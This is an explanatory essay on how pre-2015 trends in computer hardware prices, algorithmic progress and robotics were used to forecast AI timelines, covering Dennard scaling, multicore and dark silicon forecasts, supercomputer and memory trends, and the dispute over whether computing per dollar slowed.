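# Hardware, Software and Robotics Progress Before 2015 as Evidence for AI Timelines

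## What was measured, and why forecasters used it

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Few people had studied them in detail before 2015. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, the researcher Katja Grace (2015) looked for existing analyses and found only a few, even though she set a low bar for what counted as one. About half of the estimates she found were based on the falling price of computer hardware. Other work from the same years measured how fast algorithms were improving, or tried to judge progress in fields such as robotics.

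The alternative was to ask experts, but there were reasons to distrust their answers. Luke Muehlhauser explained them in *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the future of advanced AI) published in May 2013. People judge poorly when they get no feedback, and nobody has had feedback on predictions of the first human-level machine. Most surveys had also drawn too heavily on enthusiasts.

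Extrapolating trends seemed to have a better record than expert judgement. Muehlhauser cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose large database of political predictions suggests that pundits struggle to beat simple extrapolation. He also cited a 1989 survey in which David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of 43 answers, one named the right year, 1997. Thirteen fell between 1992 and 1995, 28 fell between 1998 and 2056, and one was "never". The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil got the year almost exactly right by extending the trend of past improvement. One success picked out after the event is weak evidence, but in a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser also cited Mullins's 2012 study of old technology forecasts. It suggested that quantitative trend analysis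 usually did better than any other method, including expert judgement.

### Computers

The longest record is of hardware. Engineers measure a computer's speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part. Forecasters cared less about raw speed than about price-performance, the amount of computation one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when humans were plentiful, so the hardware had to get cheap first.

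Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know when computers suitable for humanlike robots would be affordable. He thought that AI programs improve about as fast as their developers get faster machines, so he treated hardware progress as a close measure of AI progress. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* charts the power and cost of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century to support his broader claim that technological change in general speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He preferred speed per dollar to the number of transistors on a chip, the measure used in Moore's law. Speed per dollar also reflects improvements in the design of the rest of the computer.

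Others kept such records for their own purposes. The economist William Nordhaus wrote a history of the cost of computing over a century and a half. In a 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used price trends from John McCallum's list of processor prices. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by Koh and Magee to 2014.

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, compared these efforts because people often used the trend to predict when hardware for AI would become cheap. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traced much of Nordhaus's data, and most of Koh and Magee's, back to Moravec. McCallum's list does not appear to draw on him directly. Several of the published curves contain the same machines, so their agreement is weaker confirmation of the trend than it would be if the datasets were independent.

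### Software

Algorithmic progress means better performance from the same hardware, or the same performance from less computation. It has no general unit, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that he was unsure what a general measure of software progress would look like. Researchers therefore measured it one problem at a time. For example, they recorded the seconds a program needs to solve a fixed puzzle, or the percentage of words a transcription program gets wrong. For games they used the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 76 percent of games, counting a draw as half a win.

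Grace (2013) compiled records of this kind, on problems from chess to factoring, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* while she was a visiting fellow at MIRI. MIRI gave the purpose as "intelligence explosion microeconomics", the study of how quickly machine intelligence might improve once improving it had become a software problem. Her figures therefore bear most directly on what happens after human-level AI, and using them to estimate when it will arrive goes beyond their original purpose.

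Many of the numbers came from people measuring their own fields for ordinary professional reasons. Contests for satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) have published solving times since 2002. The Swedish Chess Computer Association kept ratings of chess programs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested speech recognition. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert, reported how much faster the methods for a production-planning problem had become.

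Grace advised readers to consider the motives behind such figures. Someone writing a report to argue for large computer simulations, for instance, might well choose the algorithms that had improved fastest. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when people choose problems to study because they already know that progress on them was fast or slow. She trusted competitions, whose organisers set the test before anyone knows the result, more than histories written afterwards.

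### Robots

For robots, the quantity of interest is versatility, the range of tasks and surroundings in which one robot can work without being rebuilt or reprogrammed. Robotics had no equivalent of the chess rating lists, and none of Grace's six domains covers it.

Versatility is hard to measure partly because someone must first list the tasks and surroundings that matter and decide how much each one counts. Grace noticed the same problem with speech recognition, where it is easy to test accuracy in one setting but hard to measure the range of settings in which a program works well, weighted by how much people want to use it in each. Timing robots on a single task would have produced a tidy data series, but it would have measured only their speed.

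There was also little historical change to plot. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to a typical AI or robotics program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing power got cheaper, but research groups also spent less on each machine, going from ten-million-dollar computers in the 1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s.

He could rank robot vision tasks by the computing each one needs. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex patches of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He put coarse three-dimensional awareness at 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter at 10,000, where, he wrote, "the data fades". The ranking doesn't show how many of these tasks a single robot could manage.

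Forecasters relied on judgement where no one had a way to measure progress directly. In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA between 1985 and 1993, began asking people with about twenty years in an AI subfield how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* lists their answers, two of which are from robotics. Hanson wanted to base a forecast on how fast fields had progressed in the past. He asked about each field as its members had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes.

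### Exponential growth and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal span of time, and linearly when it increases by the same amount. Kurzweil illustrated the difference with the old story of an inventor who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the inventor has about four billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. After all 64 he has 18 million trillion.

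On an ordinary chart of that story, the first half of the board looks like a flat line along the bottom. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is getting shorter, as Moravec and Kurzweil both reported for computers. If the line flattens, the growth rate has fallen, though the quantity may still be rising fast.

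Some sources give growth as the time for a tenfold rise and others as the time to double. Since a tenfold rise is about 3.32 doublings, the conversion is

doubling time = tenfold time × log₁₀ 2 ≈ tenfold time × 0.301

AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. That is a doubling every 4 × 0.301 = 1.2 years, or growth of 78 percent a year. The table converts this rate and others that AI Impacts has reported for different periods and measures.

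| Tenfold rise takes | Doubling takes | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% |
| 5 years | 1.5 years | 58% |
| 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 10 years | 3.0 years | 26% |
| 16 years | 4.8 years | 15% |

Forecasters put up with very rough inputs partly because, on a fast exponential trend, even a large error changes the predicted date relatively little. Suppose someone underestimates the computation that an AI needs by a factor of a thousand. If the trend is tenfold growth every four years, the mistake moves the date by only 12 years. If tenfold growth takes sixteen years, it moves the date by 48.

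### Human-level and transformative AI

Before 2015, forecasters usually tried to predict the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They called roughly this idea "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence", among other names. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" in nearly the same words as the definition above, for a survey of experts in 2014.

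The definition leaves a lot open, as Muehlhauser showed in his 2016 review by making it more specific. His version is a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list, after six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might prefer 70 percent of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human worker. Those two machines could arrive many years apart. Forecasters rarely said which they had in mind, so two who named different years may not have disagreed.

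"Transformative AI" came later. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it on 6 May 2016 as Open Philanthropy's own term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI passes by meeting any one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
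- It could do, at about human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, for example as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of "transformative AI", the earliest by Karnofsky. They found all four somewhat ambiguous but recommended the term because AI might have enormous effects without resembling a human mind. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined it instead as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) still preferred the term to "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level intelligence".

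The change from "human-level AI" to "transformative AI" matters for scoring the old forecasts. Karnofsky meant his term to be less restrictive. Human-level AI would very likely count as transformative, but an AI could transform the world through a few fields of science while falling well short of human ability elsewhere. A forecast made in 2010 of when human-level AI would arrive therefore gives, at most, a latest date for transformative AI. The state of the economy in the predicted year would not settle whether the forecaster was right.

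### From a trend to a date

One way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and extend the trend in computing prices to the year when that much becomes affordable. Moravec and Kurzweil both made these brain-equivalence forecasts, which typically add a guess at how much longer the software will take.

The other way, which Hanson proposed, is to estimate what share of the distance to human ability a field has covered over a known number of years, and then calculate how long the rest will take. If a field has covered a quarter of the distance in twenty years, it has sixty years to go at the same rate. AI Impacts notes that the method needs this rate to be constant.

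Either way, the measured quantity has to imply the ability the forecaster cares about. Muehlhauser framed this as a search for a measure that progresses predictably enough to extrapolate and that, at a given level, "robustly implies the arrival of Strong AI". As far as he knew in 2013, nobody had found one.

The price-performance of computer hardware was close to predictable, but its improvement did not imply that AI would arrive. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had based his own prediction on hardware, conceded in 2003 that the world might acquire enough hardware for AI and still lack the software. Chess ratings rose nearly as regularly and allowed direct comparison with human players, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was exceptional only at chess.

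Each estimate of the distance covered is somebody's impression of a single subfield. These estimates look safer because they refer to human ability from the start, but to get from them to human-level AI, a forecaster must know how the subfields add up. Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew how to divide up human abilities, or how much each one matters. Grace gave a reason to expect that progress on well-defined metrics will tend to overstate the progress people care about. Whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer qualities, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work.

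## Processor speed, memory and supercomputers from 2004 to 2015

Clock speed was the easiest hardware figure to look up, and journalists and advertisers long used it as shorthand for a computer's speed. A processor completes a small step of its work at each tick of its clock, billions of times a second. Clock speeds rose about a hundredfold per decade until around 2004, when the growth almost stopped. The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a committee report edited by Samuel Fuller and Lynette Millett. The committee expected clock speeds to at most double each decade from then on.

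### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A chip's transistors are tiny switches. Flipping one takes energy, because the voltage has to charge the wiring attached to it, and that energy ends up as heat. The power a chip uses is roughly

P ∝ N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors that switch at each tick, C is the capacitance of each one (how much charge it needs per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it saves a lot of power.

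In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to exploit this, using a method now called Dennard scaling. Engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, the usual step from one generation of chips to the next, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area and each switches 1.4 times as fast, but the area gives off no more heat than before. The table compares this with what happens if the voltage stays the same.

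| Change per generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | × 0.36 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold, and to lower the supply voltage without slowing the switch, engineers had to lower the threshold too. But electrons vary in energy, and a few have enough to get across even when the transistor is off. Each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold increases this leakage about tenfold. It was too small to matter when thresholds were near 800 millivolts, but at 400 millivolts it would be about 10,000 times larger.

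By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, leakage was adding noticeably to total power, and engineers largely stopped lowering the threshold voltage. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, wrote that transistor counts had grown tenfold in a decade while the supply voltage had dropped by only 30 percent. Under Dennard's rules, the voltage would have dropped by about two thirds on a chip of constant size.

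Chips had little room to run hotter. The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts, and even that required massive heat sinks and local fans. Designers had already used up most of the margin by raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved through the 1990s. They split each instruction into shorter steps so that each clock cycle had less work to complete. A cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. This increased power use. If Intel had made its i486 and its later Pentium 4 with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would have been about six times as fast and used 23 times the power. The number of delays per cycle could not fall much further, so growth in clock speeds would probably have slowed somewhat even if the voltage had kept falling.

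Growth in the speed of actual programs slowed less than the clock figures suggest. On the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of programs for timing processors, single-processor speed grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years. Growth fell to 23 percent a year after Dennard scaling ended and then to 12 percent, according to the chip-design company Cadence, which cites a chart by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. The doubling time therefore rose from under two years to a little over three, and then to about six.

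The best-known graph in the National Research Council report is easy to misread because its caption gives the growth of "processor performance" after 2004 as a factor of two per decade, but the graph shows clock speed. Processors were still doing more work per clock cycle, and growth of 23 percent a year would multiply performance by eight in a decade. Clock speeds were also still rising, though more slowly than before. According to figures in *The death of CPU scaling*, a 2012 article that circulated on the Beowulf mailing list, top clock speeds rose 33 percent from 2007 to 2011, compared with 300 percent from 1994 to 1998.

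### Several cores, and the programs that can use them

Moore's law, in its original sense of more transistors per chip, continued after 2004, so chipmakers had to find another use for the transistors. Doubling the transistors in a single processor made it only about 50 percent faster, a pattern Intel's engineers called Pollack's rule. Using them to build two processors on the same chip could double the total work, at least for software that kept both busy. Each of these processors, or cores, could also be simpler and use less energy per instruction. In the interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser 2013), Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, dated the multicore era from 2004, when Intel stopped relying on single-core speed alone.

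Extra cores help only where a program has work that they can do at the same time. Adjusting the brightness of a photograph splits up easily, since each part of the picture can go to a different core. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before doesn't split at all. Most programs are a mixture, and in 1967 the IBM designer Gene Amdahl worked out what the mixture implies. If a fraction f of the running time can be divided among n cores and the rest cannot, then

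speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90 percent of a program's work can be divided among cores, the program runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores as on one. More cores can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the other 10 percent of the work still takes as long as it does on one core.

Amdahl's formula applies to a job of fixed size. People with more cores often take on a bigger job, such as a larger database or a finer simulation, and the part that grows is usually the divisible part. If the program above spends a tenth of its time on fixed, indivisible work and the rest on data that can grow with the number of cores, 16 cores do 14.5 times as much work as one core in the same time. Training neural networks on graphics processors later benefited from this kind of parallelism.

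Ordinary software benefited much less. The National Research Council found in 2011 that developers could make reasonable use of two or four cores by running separate tasks on each, but had mostly failed to divide a single task among cores. It knew of no alternative to parallel computing for sustaining growth in performance, and of no convincing general way to program for it. In slides for a talk, Hennessy (2020) blamed Amdahl's law for ending the "easy" part of the multicore era.

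### The dark silicon forecast

Adding cores did not solve the heat problem. If transistors keep shrinking while voltage barely falls, a chip will eventually hold more cores than it can power at once. The part of the chip that must stay off is called dark silicon.

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to calculate how much of it there would be and what it would cost in speed. They combined three models:

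- The transistor model covered changes in size, speed and power over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. One version used the industry's official roadmap, the ITRS, and the other used more cautious figures from Shekhar Borkar.
- The core model gave the best speed a single core could reach for a given amount of power and area. The team collected data on 152 real processors and fitted the curves to 20 of the 45-nanometre ones.
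- The multicore model extended Amdahl's formula to whole chips, including designs that resemble graphics processors. It allowed for memory delays and for how far each of 12 highly parallel test programs could be divided.

The team then searched for the fastest possible chip for each program, within the area and power of a high-end four-core chip from 2008. They meant the result as an upper bound, and most of their simplifications made multicore chips look better than they would be in practice.

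Even so, the projected average speed-up over the five generations was 7.9 times with the roadmap's figures and 3.7 times with Borkar's, whereas doubling every generation would have given 32. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues call the first shortfall a "nearly 24-fold gap", which overstates it, because 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9. The projected chip is about a quarter as fast as the old trend would have made it. They expected 21 percent of a chip to be powered off ("dark") at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8.

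Both power and the difficulty of dividing up programs limited the gains. Eight of the 12 programs sped up no more than tenfold even when the team let the power budget rise almost without limit, because their work could not be divided finely enough. When the team assumed that programmers could make 99 percent of every program's work divisible, most programs sped up only about fifteenfold before power limited them.

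This mattered to AI forecasters because chipmakers pay for each new generation of factories by selling faster chips. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that if the new transistors couldn't be put to use, the industry might stop shrinking them for lack of profit, well before it reached a physical limit. He acknowledged that some colleagues thought the paper too pessimistic, though his early measurements suggested it was too optimistic. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that designers need not leave cores dark and would do better not to.

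The forecast was partly correct. Slides from a computer architecture course at Simon Fraser University show core counts growing by about 1.4 times per generation between 65 and 32 nanometres, rather than doubling as the multicore plan had projected. Designers of server chips later added cores much faster. The hardware site ServeTheHome charted server processors up to 2025 and expected an Intel chip with 288 cores, 72 times as many as the forecast's four-core starting point.

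That number is consistent with the forecast, which didn't rule out large core counts. In the roadmap version, the ideal 8-nanometre chip had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90 percent of its speed-up on the test programs. Server operators can use hundreds of cores because they handle thousands of unrelated requests, but they too have had trouble getting the full benefit. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Intel makes major play in server efficiency* (2025), potential gains in server efficiency had returned to their historical trend but had become harder to achieve, and a new server that is badly configured or underused can be less efficient than an old one.

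I would not score the 7.9 itself as a hit or a miss.

Core counts can't test the 2011 paper's forecast of a 7.9-fold gain, because the forecast was for a chip of fixed area and power running 12 particular programs, and a core count specifies neither area nor power. The forecast period also changed. The paper followed the roadmap in placing 8-nanometre chips in 2024, which makes the gain since 2008 about 14 percent a year. By 2013 Esmaeilzadeh was describing the same gain as ten years' growth, or 23 percent a year. The share of dark silicon is no easier to check, since designers can also run cores slowly, or use the area for memory and for specialised circuits that are idle most of the time.

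### Supercomputers

Supercomputers were highly parallel long before 2004, so their speed depended less on clock speed. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations, a task that divides well among processors.

The editors of the TOP500 list of supercomputers reported in 2014 that the speed of the last-place machine grew 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55 percent a year after that, so its doubling time rose from about 13 months to about 19. A few very large new machines at the top kept the combined speed of all 500 close to its old trend until about 2013, when its growth slowed too. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 and still held it at the end of 2015.

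The slowdown came about four years after the break in clock speeds, probably because buyers could make up for slower progress in each processor by installing more of them. Installing more processors costs more money and uses more electricity, and TOP500 speeds don't measure either. The National Research Council cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that a supercomputer built to model the climate would have needed 179 megawatts with general-purpose processors and 2.5 megawatts with custom chips. The TOP500 record is therefore better evidence of when somebody could first assemble a given amount of computing power than of when it would become cheap, which is what Moravec wanted to know.

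### Memory and disks

A fast processor is of little use without memory to hold its data, so a forecast based on processors alone assumes that memory will keep up. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Muehlhauser and Rieber checked whether memory had kept up. They were responding to popular books, including Kurzweil's, that had left many readers thinking every information technology always improves exponentially.

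The capacity per dollar of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then more slowly. Hennessy and Patterson described a similar slowdown in the capacity of a single DRAM chip, which doubled every 18 months for two decades, every two years from 1998, and only once from 2006 to 2010. They attributed the first slowdown to manufacturing difficulties.

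The decline in the cost of SRAM, the faster and more expensive memory that processors use for data they need immediately, had slowed much earlier. The cost fell sharply between 1980 and 1990 and has fallen more gradually since.

The price of hard disks per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, and they were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote in 2014. Companies struggled if they had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper, and some could not deliver what they had planned. The floods explain the jump in prices well, but they are a weaker explanation for the nearly three years of little progress that followed. We can't tell from prices alone how much of that was due to flood damage and how much to a slowdown that was coming anyway.

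### Kurzweil's clock-speed projection

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) included a graph in which clock speed kept rising exponentially to 2016. For the years from 2001, he relied on the 2002 edition of the ITRS, the same industry roadmap that Esmaeilzadeh's team later used. Actual clock speeds fell far short of the graph. The roadmap's 2009 edition projected that the clock speed of the fastest single processors would at most double each decade.

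This extrapolation failed even though Kurzweil used chipmakers' own published expectations from two years before the trend broke, rather than past data alone. Esmaeilzadeh described the ITRS as a body that sets targets for manufacturers. This may partly explain the failure, because people who set targets assume that someone will solve the problems in the way. The National Research Council estimated that by 2010 single processors were already about ten times slower than the old trend implied, and expected the gap to reach a factor of 100 by 2020.

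A defender of Kurzweil could reply that clock speed was never the measure that mattered. Muehlhauser and Rieber called his usual emphasis on computations per dollar "perfectly reasonable", because most people care about how much they can get done for their money, not how the processor does it. Kurzweil already preferred that measure in 2001, before his clock speed projection failed.

The reply works for brain-equivalence forecasts, which depend on the price of computation, provided that the eventual AI program can run on many processors at once. A brain simulation plausibly could, because neurons work in parallel. A program that has to proceed one step at a time would run slower on ten slow cores than on one fast core that costs the same. The reply also works only if computation per dollar kept growing after 2004. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that it did, but warned that dark silicon might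 slow it.

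## Computing per dollar and the dispute over a slowdown

Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) concluded that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. AI Impacts (2017) concluded that computing was getting cheaper only about a third as fast as before. Both used public data on ordinary products, but they built their series differently, as did later researchers. Knowing how such a series is built helps in comparing their results.

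### Building a price-performance series

The basic method is to divide each machine's speed by its price in constant dollars, plot the results on a logarithmic chart against release date, and fit a straight line. The choices made at each step affect a forecast of growth only if they change the line's slope. For example, if theoretical speeds are always twice as high as real ones, using them raises the whole line without changing the growth rate.

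One choice in measuring computing per dollar is whether to price whole computers or only the chips inside them. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, priced whole computers. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and a Dell desktop that contained it cost $809. Disks, ports and casing get cheaper more slowly than the processor, so including them makes the measured price of computing fall more slowly. The effect is small. On rough assumptions, Nordhaus estimated that without them the price would have fallen by 48 percent a year over four decades, instead of 45 percent.

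The type of processor matters more. A central processing unit (CPU) runs a computer's ordinary programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, and by 2017 GPUs were substantially cheaper than CPUs for the same amount of arithmetic. A series that switches from CPUs to GPUs therefore has a one-time jump that doesn't appear in the data for either type of chip alone.

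Speed can mean a theoretical peak, calculated from a chip's specifications, or a score on a benchmark such as SPEC. Peaks are easier to find but higher than the speeds users get. AI Impacts thought the excess was roughly constant over time, so it wouldn't affect the slope of the trend. Benchmarks are closer to real use, but they can give different growth rates. When Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 machines over 11 months, performance per dollar grew 27 percent a year on one and 46 percent on the other. He asked the publishers why and got no explanation.

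The measured rate of progress also depends on whether a benchmark times one task or many at once. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) used both kinds of SPEC score for CPUs. Between 2000 and 2005, the cost of whole-number calculation fell at a rate of tenfold every 3.9 years when they counted how many copies of a program a machine could complete in a given time, and tenfold every 9 years when they timed a single copy.

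Some estimates of progress also differ by number format. Processors can work with numbers 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits long, and they can usually do more operations per second on shorter ones. AI Impacts found that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved on GPUs in five years, and guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing it for 32-bit speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites Bergal's 2019 estimates that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, but every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch suspected that the second figure was unreliable because it depended on nine data points. In Epoch's own larger dataset, 16-bit and 32-bit performance per dollar grew at nearly the same rate.

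Most researchers use the launch price of the hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this and leaves out electricity and cooling, an omission that probably makes the trend steeper. Epoch cites an analysis of over 4,000 GPUs in which speed per watt doubled only every three to four years. If electricity prices hold steady, the cost of power per calculation falls more slowly than the cost of buying the chip, at least on Epoch's figures for purchase prices.

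An hourly rent covers the cost of both buying and running a computer. Nordhaus calculated it by charging each machine 10 percent of its price a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, spreading the total over 2,000 hours of use, and adding operating costs. A $1,000 computer thus costs 10 cents an hour before operating costs. The percentages are the same for every machine, so that part of the calculation doesn't change the slope of the trend.

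Market rents are less useful for this purpose because they also reflect competition between suppliers. According to AI Impacts, cloud computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same computation, and the price of one large cloud server fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to 62 cents in October 2017. Coyle and Hampton found that UK cloud prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition arrived.

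Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch recently estimated growth of 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in unadjusted dollars. Small differences add up over the century and a half that Nordhaus studied. Computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to the general price level, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages.

Finally, a researcher can track the best product available, every product, or the products people actually buy. The best product is the natural choice for forecasting when some amount of computation will become affordable, but this measure depends on a few record-setting machines whose prices may be wrong. An average over purchases avoids this problem, but it can change when buyers' preferences change, even if the products don't.

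### The long record

Nordhaus compiled prices and speeds for machines from the mechanical calculator to the personal computers of 2006, measuring speed as a multiple of a person calculating by hand. He found little progress before the Second World War and rapid progress after it, with the break at about 1944. The table uses his growth rates for later periods to show how long the amount of computing a dollar buys took to grow.

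| Period | Doubling took | Tenfold rise took |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 3.8 years |

The decade from 1975 was about as slow as the one that later worried AI Impacts, and the fastest decade on record followed. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous ten years' trend would have expected computing per dollar to grow about ninefold by 1995, but it grew about 1,700-fold by Nordhaus's fitted rates. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. The table also shows that "tenfold every four years", which became the standard for judging later progress, describes an unusually fast twenty years.

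Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, asked whether growth over the long run was exponential at all. They used data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006 on storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each measured with and without reference to cost. That gave six series, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that set records, and fitted a curve that includes exponential growth as a special case:

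y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the curve's starting level and initial steepness, and λ determines its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shortens by about 0.693 × |λ| years each year. With λ at −0.1, for example, it shortens by about 25 days each year.

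λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. The trouble with their curve is that a doubling time that shrinks steadily must reach zero on some date, when performance would become infinite. They pointed out that this is physically impossible, so if the curve was right about the past, the trend would have to break at some point. Their estimates of the date were too uncertain to be useful.

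They also tried a pair of exponentials joined at a break, which is how Nordhaus had described the years around the war, and Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials fit better than the first curve on five of the six series, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. This matters because curves that fit the past about equally well give very different forecasts. If growth was slow before 1944 and fast but steady afterwards, a single exponential will fit badly even though growth is not accelerating now.

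Nagy and colleagues therefore had good evidence against a constant growth rate since the nineteenth century, but little evidence that growth would keep speeding up. Their data also came from a 2006 collection, too early to show how the end of rising clock speeds had affected prices.

### The case for a slowdown

Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for Kurzweil's most recent chart or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so they relied on Koh and Magee's series, which they extended with later figures from hardware websites. AI Impacts calculated from their chart that computing per dollar had grown tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014. But it also noticed that the series, which seemed to contain only CPUs, appeared to fall sharply in the last few years, a change that a straight line fitted to all 14 years could miss.

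To look for such a change, AI Impacts needed more precise data than the long-run studies had used. In a post about the investigation, Grace (2017) explained that errors of up to a factor of a thousand in each data point hardly matter when a trend covers ten or fifteen powers of ten, but could hide all the progress made over a few years.

AI Impacts focused on GPUs because they offered the most computation per dollar, and it found two usable sources. One was Wikipedia, which listed peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices for Nvidia and AMD processors. Computation per dollar for the most cost-effective processors had risen tenfold in about ten years on one reading of the chart, and about threefold in eight years on another. These readings imply a tenfold rise every 10 to 16 years.

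The second source was Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark results with current prices. AI Impacts retrieved old copies of its list of the 50 best-value GPUs from a web archive. It tracked the 95th percentile rather than the very top entries, which appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. Performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years. Both sources, though they measured quite different things, showed slower progress than the old trend.

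But neither showed a slowdown taking place. Growth was steady from 2011 to 2017, and the evidence of slowing came from comparing it with older figures for other kinds of machine. Grace thought it possible but unlikely that the change of measure explained the result. She was also puzzled that the new prices looked much lower, or sometimes higher, than the old trends implied, since a simple slowdown should have made them higher.

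AI Impacts warned of a subtler bias toward believable results. Its researchers had repeatedly searched for mistakes after getting unbelievable results, so mistakes that led to believable ones were more likely to survive.

### Later measurements

In 2022 Epoch combined two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It found that peak 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is a tenfold rise every 8.2 years, slower than the old trend but considerably faster than AI Impacts found.

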